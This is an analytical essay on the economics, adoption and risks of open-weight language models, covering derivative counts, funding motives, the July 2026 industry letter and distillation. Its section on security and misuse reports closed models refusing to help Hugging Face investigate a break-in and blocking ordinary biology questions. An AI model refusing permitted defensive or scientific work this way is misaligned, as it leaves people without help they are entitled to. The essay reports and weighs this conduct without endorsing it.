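Developers often publish the models they derive from open ones, and Hugging Face records which model each one started from. It counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen in March 2026. By August there were 151,448, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models, and developers were adding 180 to 210 a day, according to figures quoted by Constellation Research. That pace would bring the total to a little over 170,000 by the end of November, which matches the latest count in 凤凰网. Alibaba itself reported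 more than 300,000 in August, so it must define derivatives more broadly.

Many derivatives are the same model in another format. One of the largest sources in August was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed copies and versions prepared for fine-tuning. AI agents created about one in seven of Hugging Face's new repositories in September. Lambert and Brand tried to filter out such repositories by ignoring copies repackaged for local use and anything with five or fewer downloads. Qwen was still the starting point for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026.

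The repackaged copies add no new abilities, but they help spread models by letting people run them on cheaper machines. Independent developers do much of this repackaging. Their share of all Hugging Face downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

A rule that forced developers to be more open could sometimes lead customers to adapt models less. In the economic model by Xu and colleagues, a developer may keep its fee low so that customers gain experience with its model and stay when a rival arrives. If the law makes the developer publish everything that helps customers adapt models, customers can switch to the rival more easily, and the low fee may no longer keep them. The developer then charges more while it can, and customers may adapt its model less at first. This does not apply to developers that already give their models away.

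### Research built on open weights

Scientists increasingly build their studies on open models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for language models that researchers had studied or used as instruments, excluding those used only for help with writing. The search found such models in 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. It used software trained on labelled passages to separate actual use from passing mentions, with about 89% accuracy.

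Papers that used only one model family best show which models researchers prefer, because papers comparing several tend to include both open and closed ones. Among single-family papers, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. The share using open-weight models also reached 44%, and Qwen accounted for half of that.

Much of the growth came from China. After adjusting for differences such as research field, Dunivin estimates that in 2026 about 52% of papers with a Chinese institution used an open model, compared with 28% of papers with no visible link to China. Chinese models account for the whole difference, because papers with no visible link used other open models slightly more often. The trend may therefore reflect the models' low price, familiarity and skill in Chinese as much as any preference for openness.

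Open models are much weaker at doing scientific work themselves. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of such work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, according to 凤凰网. Most of the open models tested scored below 10%.

### Rival laboratories and governments

A laboratory can study the architecture of a rival's open model, train its own system on the model's answers, or build on the model, as Thinking Machines did. According to 华尔街见闻, most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese models. Some were fine-tuned, but others were only compressed, converted or adjusted to run on particular chips, so the share of Chinese-based models doesn't measure how much American laboratories learned.

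Published weights help a laboratory catch up more than they help it get ahead. When OpenAI was planning in 2016 to publish its work, critics feared that advanced AI would consist of clever algorithms, and that anyone who had them could become a frontier laboratory. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander recalls this worry and finds the present situation less frightening because people can use a published model but not improve on it. He overstates this, since fine-tuning can make a model better at a particular job, but a general advance on the frontier still takes enormous computing power.

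*Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, made a similar argument. It noted that Meta expected to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had only hundreds. It concluded that open weights were unlikely to change the advanced-model industry much but could make the market for applications more competitive. That conclusion now looks too cautious about the industry, because open models have since come within months of the frontier and probably helped push down the price of cheaper closed models. But most of the companies behind the open models had large computing budgets, so the chapter's point about computing power still holds.

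Governments also want models that a foreign supplier can't switch off. With open weights, they can adapt a model to local languages and laws and run it on domestic machines. South Korea has gone further and chosen five organisations, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, to build competitive national models. Three South Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at the same time in February 2026.

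A developer has little control over which states benefit from an open release. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes, although the licence prohibited it.

### What a developer gives up

A company that sells access to a closed model can refuse a request, record suspicious activity, suspend an account, fix a safeguard or take the model offline. A developer that has published its weights has none of these controls over copies on other people's machines. It can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Companies that host open models can still monitor their customers, but a customer can avoid this by running the model privately.

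A study cited by Özcan and colleagues found that users can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it for another purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after an open release, so it encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on the model.

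People get around the safeguards on closed models too. But once the provider finds out, it can fix the problem for every user at once, whereas old copies of an open model stay as they were.

Many users want a model that its developer can't control. Alexander argues that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, since a company that rents out a model can restrict what customers do with it. But a release that gives users this independence also leaves the developer unable to stop criminals from using the model.

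### Is the lag long enough to prepare?

Those who worry most about open releases expect dangerous abilities to become available to everyone within months of appearing in frontier models. Özcan and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, to which experts from 30 countries contributed. They describe a broad consensus that future models would very likely give significant help to motivated people with average expertise, in areas ranging from new pathogens to automated cyberattacks. This was a forecast, and in July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against taking that as proof of safety.

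In May 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios notes that Kimi K3 appeared ten weeks later and rivalled the leading American models on key tests. Most of those tests did not measure hacking. K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models, and British government tests put other open models from 2026 four to seven months behind.

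Alexander thinks that open models are less of a threat because they lag by about six months, at least when it comes to AI escaping human control. If the leading closed models are safe before open models become dangerous, they can warn people and help them prepare. They will also still be more capable than the dangerous open models. Alexander admits that nobody yet knows how to make the closed models safe in this sense.

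A lag of a few months between frontier and open models is enough only if defenders can prepare within it. If they need longer, people are exposed for the extra time. Suppose a frontier model learns to exploit a new kind of software flaw, and open models can do the same four months later. A large company that needs three months to repair its systems is ready in time. A small one that takes a year is exposed for eight months, or for five if the lag is seven months.

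The preparation time is useful only if someone notices the ability in frontier models and tells the people who need to act. Özcan and colleagues say too little testing happens in advance, so the world may learn that a model was dangerous only after its release.

For crime and terrorism, Alexander relies on an early disaster to serve as the warning, because governments rarely prepare for a disaster that hasn't happened but react strongly once one has. Alexander expects that a costly wave of AI hacking would lead them to ban open models long before the internet collapsed, and would rather wait for such a wave than put political effort into a ban now.

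A ban at that point would prevent new releases but leave existing copies in circulation. This may be tolerable for hacking, because defenders keep fixing the flaws an old model can find. Criminals can improve an old model with fine-tuning and better software, but they would still be attacking systems that newer models had helped to secure. Biological threats may not fade the same way, since an old model's advice about a pathogen could remain dangerous until there was a vaccine or treatment.

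Alexander finds bioterrorism more worrying but expects a small attack to give warning of a larger one. Most such attackers are incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks Wikipedia lists is zero. AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. But the median is a poor guide to this risk because nearly all the harm could come from one exceptional attack.

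The essay also raises a strong objection to its own argument. Attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be none between the mild stage and the catastrophic one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone attempts an attack once every two years on average and AI passes from one stage to the other in six months. The chance of at least one attempt in that time is

1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%.

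Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If it made them four times as frequent, the chance of a warning would rise to about 63%, still leaving about a 37% chance of none.

In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, an essay for the Wilson Center, a US research institute, Frank doubts that a lack of written information is what holds back biological attackers. They also need practical skill, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and they have to get past the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Frank would strengthen those controls directly. The argument is stronger for biology than for hacking, where a model can carry out much of the attack itself.

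Frank also argues that open models help defenders find and repair security flaws. Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 supports this. Closed models refused to help it investigate a break-in, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Developers of closed models could partly solve this problem by loosening restrictions for trusted defenders, but someone would have to decide who counts as trusted, and a small organisation under attack might not get approval in time.

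### Does open research speed up the frontier?

Open releases could speed up frontier development if leading laboratories learn from what outsiders do with them. In an online discussion of whether publishing weights brings advanced AI closer, one participant argued that the Llama and Grok releases hadn't done so, because neither revealed an interesting idea about design or training. Anyone who runs a model can see its architecture, but can't tell from the weights how the developer chose the data, which experiments failed or how to train something better.

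Others in the discussion pointed to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that was never the best of its kind. Outsiders still used it to develop ways to control a picture's composition, keep a character consistent and merge models, and they had begun to do similar things with language models. A sceptic replied that merging had probably done almost nothing to advance frontier models, and that developers would have discovered the useful techniques for agents through paid services anyway.

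Research outside the frontier laboratories has grown a great deal. At the latest meetings of three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one, according to 凤凰网. NTIA lists research on compressing models, running them more efficiently and testing them among the likely benefits of open weights. But it notes that outsiders often lack computing power and training data, and that developers of open models generally can't see how people use them. This evidence doesn't show how much the frontier laboratories have gained, because they don't publish which outside ideas they adopt.

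Open models also give people experience, which gives frontier laboratories more skilled people to hire. A student can learn to fine-tune Qwen, for example, and later join one of these laboratories. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters.

If income lost to open models cuts a laboratory's training budget by a quarter, discoveries from open research have to make its training a third more efficient to cancel the loss. Only discoveries the laboratory wouldn't have made itself in the same period count towards that third.

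Methods published alongside the weights could matter more than the weights. Moonshot reported a 2.5-fold efficiency gain for K3. At a laboratory whose spending quadruples every year, a gain that large would equal about eight months of spending growth. But Moonshot compared K3 with its own earlier model, and a more advanced laboratory may already have had methods just as good.

Publishing model weights may also help safety research more than capability research. Safety researchers often want to check the properties of a finished model, which published weights let them do, while researchers trying to train a better model learn less from a finished one. NTIA also mentions a risk that reliance on open models could weaken the incentive to pay for expensive capability research.

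### What closed models would have spread anyway

Free and cheap closed services would probably have brought AI to most ordinary users even without open weights. OpenAI has 900 million weekly users, most of whom pay nothing, while 13 million people had Hugging Face accounts in 2025. This comparison is rough, because many people use open models through apps and hosts without a Hugging Face account.

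Cheap closed models could also replace many of the open ones that businesses use. When Nagle and Yue simulated removing open models from OpenRouter in 2025, buyers' total spending rose by no more than 3.5%. But their simulation kept closed models' prices fixed. Without open competitors, closed models would probably have cost more, so some of the access people get through cheap closed models is due to open ones.

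Closed services are a poorer substitute for open models when people need to change a model or keep control of it. Some research requires access to the weights. A farmer without a phone signal can't use a remote service, and a government can't rely on one that another government may suspend, as happened to foreign users of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Rival laboratories can still train their models on a closed model's answers, but they can't build directly on its weights.

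How much open weights add to the danger of misuse depends on how well closed providers' restrictions work, not just on what their models can produce. Frank argues that closed models can provide much of the same text about biological weapons as open models. But a closed provider can refuse to answer and can investigate customers who keep asking. Alexander describes how readily Claude Fable blocked ordinary biology questions, which shows that the restrictions are real but also get in the way of legitimate work.

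One developer's decision to withhold a model usually makes much less difference than a decision by all developers to do so. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both solved 69% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, so users who lost access to one could use the other for much of the same work. If a comparable open model would appear two months later anyway, withholding the earlier one delays the spread by only two months. A ban on only American developers would leave most of the supply in place, since Chinese models accounted for 56% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted.

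## Who pays for open models, and can the supply last?

Most of the companies that pay for open models earn their money from something else, or hope to. Nvidia sells chips, Microsoft rents out computing power, Meta sells advertising, and Chinese laboratories sell subscriptions to models that anyone can download. Free models can keep reducing the frontier laboratories' profits only if these companies keep releasing good ones. They were still doing so in late 2026, but some had tightened their licences. A developer also has the least reason to give a model away when it is the best on the market.

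### What a company gains by giving a model away

Volunteers can write open-source software with little more than their time. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that training a model also takes expensive hardware and electricity, so somebody has to fund it.

A company may get that money back by selling a complement, a product that people buy more of when another is cheap. Nvidia is the clearest case, because people need chips to run any model. In March 2026 it announced that it would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models and the infrastructure, staff and software around them, according to *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026). Assuming Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar of chip sales after production costs, it would need about $7.4 billion of additional sales a year to cover the annual expense of $5.2 billion. Those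 sales would equal only about 1% of the nearly $700 billion that the large cloud firms are spending on AI in 2026.

Artzi suggests that Nvidia also has a defensive motive. If many companies train and run models, few of them will be big enough to design their own chips. Microsoft is big enough, and it plans to introduce its Maia 300 chip in 2027. Patience says the chip will make Microsoft less dependent on both Nvidia and OpenAI.

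Microsoft can charge for computing power on its Azure cloud whether a customer runs an open or closed model. It is also OpenAI's largest shareholder, and 吕 interprets Microsoft's support for open models as a hedge against relying on a single closed supplier.

Meta has no cloud business that would benefit in this way, but it has few model sales to lose. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in 2024 that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue or its ability to invest in research, according to Fortune (2025). A free model from Meta also makes it harder for rivals to charge a premium.

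Meta loses some data by giving away weights. According to Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* page, Meta sells one version of Muse Spark 1.2 for just 10 cents per million input tokens and 20 cents per million output tokens, on condition that it can train on what customers send and receive. Meta gets no such data from people who run the downloaded weights at home.

Nathan Lambert, a developer of open models, doubts that such indirect benefits can justify spending billions. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, he argues that very few companies have a real financial reason to build open models, and that Nvidia is the only obvious one. He compares open models with Android and Chrome, which Google gave away so that no other company could come between it and its search users, while keeping the code for search and advertising closed. By the same logic, a company that makes its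 money selling access to its model would undercut its own business by publishing the weights.

Chinese start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai sell access to models they have published. A good release wins them users and attention without a sales team, and investors have funded AI companies that had less of both. Lambert notes that the start-ups' coding subscriptions are in high demand even though the models are open, because most people would rather pay for a cheap service than run a model themselves. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that developers of open models earn money by adapting them for particular customers and by building agents. But other companies can host the same weights, which limits how much the developer can charge.

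The Chinese government may be paying part of the cost of open models. Artzi thinks the rise of China's open laboratories fits the country's history of subsidising new industries, but says outsiders probably can't tell how financially independent they are. State support would make the supply depend less on profits and more on politics. A government that pays for open models to gain influence abroad could stop once it had that influence, or decide that the best models were too valuable to share.

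### The letter of July 2026

After Kimi K3 appeared, the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of copying American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A group of companies led by Microsoft responded with an open letter on 24 July.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models let organisations keep expensive frontier models for problems that need them and use cheaper ones elsewhere. Its signatories concede that nobody can control weights after release, but oppose "premature restrictions". They also ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and tests.

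Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories on the first day. Later counts by IT之家, in *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026), and by Willison show that the list grew quickly.

| Date | Signatories | Companies that had signed | Companies that had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta | OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Anthropic |
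| 26 July | 50 | Also OpenAI, Google, AMD | Amazon, Anthropic |
| 2 August | 235 | Also Amazon | Anthropic |

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open-weight AI. The first 25 names fit this pattern well. Amazon's delay may also fit, since Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor. OpenAI and Google fit less well because both mostly sell closed models.

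The signatories ask the government not to restrict open models, but the letter doesn't commit any of them to releasing one, so signing it may have required little of them. The letter is therefore better evidence of what companies want from Washington than of how many models they will give away.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they widen access and strengthen competition in some uses. But he disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic had made the letter's argument on its own behalf in June, when Washington forced Fable 5 offline.

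Amodei instead wants stricter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale copying of American models, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He says protecting Anthropic from competition has never been the goal. But the strongest open models come from China, so the first two measures would probably weaken Anthropic's free competitors even without a ban.

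### Which models are worth giving away?

Economists have tried to work out when openness is profitable. In an economic model by Xu and colleagues, a developer licenses its AI model to a company that builds an application with it. The developer chooses a fee and a level of openness, meaning how much information, how many tools and what rights it offers. In the second period, a rival developer arrives with its own AI model.

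Openness makes the first developer's model cheaper to adapt, which encourages use. But it also makes it easier for the application company to leave, because the company can reuse some of the published material with the rival's model. The experience the company builds up through use can keep it from leaving. Xu and colleagues call this effect the data flywheel, and the developer's best strategy depends on how strong it is.

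| Strength of learning | Strategy | Fee | Openness | In the second period, the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Harvest | High | Full | Switches to the rival |
| Moderate | Defend | High | Restricted, but less so as learning gets stronger | Stays |
| Strong | Dominate | Low | Greater, but still partial | Stays |

A developer that expects to lose its customers anyway therefore has no reason to withhold anything. Once it has a chance of keeping them, it shares less. It can share more again when customers' experience with its model ties them to it strongly enough.

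A law requiring full openness can lead a developer to raise its fee instead of trying to keep its customers. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap if the harm from the higher fee in the first period exceeds the benefit of easier switching in the second. The trap can disappear if customers can take their experience to a rival.

If a government pays part of the cost of using a model, a developer following the low-fee strategy may raise its fee by more than the subsidy and publish less, so the application company pays more than before. In other cases, a small subsidy leads the developer to make its model fully open.

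These results apply best to companies that charge for the use of their models, because Xu and colleagues assume that the developer collects a fee even when its model is fully open. They also hold the quality of the underlying AI model fixed, so their analysis can't show how openness affects how fast the frontier advances.

In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Mahyar Habibi considers a company that develops a model and uses it in its own products. Publishing the model lets outsiders improve it, which makes those products better, but the company gives up the licence fees it could earn by keeping the model closed. Habibi predicts that companies are most likely to publish if they own a significant but not too large share of the applications that could use the model.

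A simplified version shows why. Let s be a company's share of those applications. Suppose outsiders would make improvements worth $100 million × (1 − s) across all applications, and the company would receive the fraction s of that value. Publishing would also cost it $20 million × (1 − s) in licence fees from outsiders. Its gain from publishing, in millions of dollars, is then

(1 − s)(100s − 20).

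With 5% of the applications, the company loses about $14 million by publishing, because other firms get nearly all the benefit. With 50%, it gains $15 million. With 95%, it gains less than $4 million because few outsiders are left to help, so even modest release costs could make publishing unprofitable.

Habibi's data support parts of this theory. For every 10 points by which a model beat the best existing open model on a 100-point test, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. Companies were less likely to publish than other organisations, but large technology companies were about 20% more likely to publish than other companies. Research activity among language-model researchers also rose after Meta released Llama, which suggests that outsiders contribute.

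None of these findings directly tests whether companies with a very large share of applications become less open. The theory also doesn't explain DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai very well, since they own few applications compared with Google or Meta. They may care more about attracting users and investors, or about government support.

The finding about quality matters more for the future supply, and Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. In their model, a developer's income before costs is

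(εω + δ(1 − ω)) × R,

where R is the revenue that the model generates for everyone, ω is its openness on a scale from 0 to 1, δ is the share of revenue the developer could collect from a closed model, and ε is the value of the reputation it gains from an open one. Suppose δ is 50% and ε is 20%. Full openness then costs the developer $3 million if R is $10 million, but $30 million if R is $100 million.

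Openness can also raise R by encouraging other companies to improve the model. But in this analysis the size of their improvement doesn't depend on how good the model already was, so the improvement matters less for a strong model than for a weak one. Developers therefore tend to close their best models and open weaker ones.

Free models pose a limited threat to frontier laboratories because a developer that caught up with the frontier could charge for its next model. It would then have more reason to keep that model closed, just when giving it away would hurt the leaders most.

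### Is the supply shrinking?

In 2026 there were signs that developers were becoming less willing to give their models away. Alderson noted in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Alibaba was releasing more models first, or only, through its paid service, and that the French company Mistral had put conditions on commercial use. DeepSeek, by contrast, had made its licence more permissive.

Moonshot's terms became stricter within a few months. The licence for Kimi K2.6, released in April, required products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. K3's licence instead requires larger hosting companies to reach an agreement with Moonshot, which may help explain why most hosts at first charged the same price as Moonshot. Such terms reduce the pressure on closed-model developers to cut prices, but they could give Moonshot more money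 to train its next open model.

Meta has been less consistent. In April 2026 it kept the weights of Muse Spark private and gave only a few partners access, which Fortune (2026) considered even more restrictive than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Alderson took this as further evidence that open models were disappearing.

Four months later, Meta changed direction by releasing Muse Glimmer, a family of small models for laptops, and promising to open Muse Spark 1.2 (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Zuckerberg argued in an essay that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with China's. Nolan suggests that Meta also wanted to win political support and to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

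Meta kept its promise in October by releasing Muse Spark Open. Muse Glimmer has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, but the larger Muse Spark Open has commercial restrictions. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says only that "many developers" can use it for free. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Meta is therefore giving away its second-best model, as the theories of Habibi and of Qiu and colleagues would predict.

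Other American companies are building open models. Amazon has released Ergo, Thinking Machines has published its first model, and Brookings lists the start-ups Poolside and Reflection. But developers of open models have raised far less venture capital than OpenAI or Anthropic. Lambert expects a shortage of money to leave only the best few competing at the frontier, and recommends that the others build small, cheap models for narrow tasks.

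Lambert also wrote in the spring that open models had always been 6 to 18 months behind and would probably fall further behind. They have not done so yet, and by Raschka's measure, the lag at release shrank between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. The financial argument could still prove right, because a company can spend investors' money for several years before it has to make a profit.

A few developers releasing open models are enough to keep pressure on prices. If four developers each had a 50% chance of stopping within a year, and they decided independently, the chance that all four would stop would be only about 6%. But the decisions of Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba aren't independent, because all four are subject to the same government and the same American limits on chip sales. A single policy change could affect all of them.

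If new releases stopped, existing open models would remain available but fall further behind the frontier every month. They would still be an alternative to the frontier laboratories' models for routine work, but the laboratories could charge more for work that only their newest models can do.

### Copying from the leaders

Open models may also depend on the closed ones they compete with. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions or tasks, collects its answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. This takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch. Companies often distill their own models, as Meta did when it trained Muse Glimmer on the outputs of Muse Spark. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model without permission.

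If open developers rely on copying, a slower frontier also slows them down. Suppose the frontier advances 10 points a year and open models are four months, or 3.3 points, behind (these numbers are invented). If the frontier then slows to 5 points a year, the copied part of open models' progress also slows by half four months later.

| Source of open models' progress | Their eventual pace | What happens to the gap |
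|---|---|---|
| Only copying | 5 points a year | It remains four months but shrinks to 1.7 points |
| Half copying, half original work | 7.5 points a year | Open models catch up after 12 months |
| Only original work | 10 points a year | Open models catch up after 8 months |

Developers who only copy can never overtake the leaders, so a laboratory always has four months to sell each new model before a free equivalent appears. But its lead shrinks from 3.3 points to 1.7, so customers will probably pay less for the model.

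If the laboratories then decided that four months of sales weren't worth the cost of training, progress would stop for the copiers too, because they would have nothing new to copy. Developers who did original work could carry on and take over the frontier. Copying therefore limits how far free models can undercut paid ones, but it also makes it more plausible that only governments would pay for frontier models, as in Dean Ball's scenario.

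### How much of the progress is copied?

No one seems to have directly measured how much distillation improves open models. Amodei says it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but can't make them equal or better. If he is right, distillation is a major reason the lag is as short as it is, but his company, Anthropic, loses sales to these models and wants the government to stop the copying.

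Moonshot has the opposite interest. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, told an interviewer that K3's improvement came mainly from original work on its architecture and that the model was not a distilled copy, according to 吕. But an original architecture doesn't rule out distillation, because a developer can design its own architecture and still train the model on the outputs of another company's model.

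Lambert gives distillation a smaller role and thinks it "helps a bit". Distillation is also becoming harder. A developer copying a chatbot could train on its complete answers. For agents, the most valuable training material is now the environments in which they learn by trial and error and the prompts that set their tasks, and laboratories can keep both secret. Alderson adds that a developer needs a strong model of its own to start from. If developers stopped publishing such models, newcomers would find it harder to catch up by distillation.

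Artzi notes that some people doubt the recent accusations because Anthropic launched Fable 5 only about a month before Moonshot launched K3, which left little time for K3 to learn from Fable 5. K3 could still have learned from earlier models.

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The signatories of the July letter, who by then included OpenAI, defended distillation as a normal technique. They agreed that unlawfully extracting value from closed models was a legitimate concern, but wanted it handled through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Amodei endorsed that approach, so the disagreement is mostly about which copying is unlawful and how harshly to punish it.

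If copying matters as much as Amodei says, stopping it would give laboratories longer to profit from each model. In the earlier example of a million customers, if the lag doubled from four months to eight, the upgrade would bring in about $73 million instead of about $36 million, which is still less than it cost to train. People who rely on free models would wait four months longer for the same abilities.
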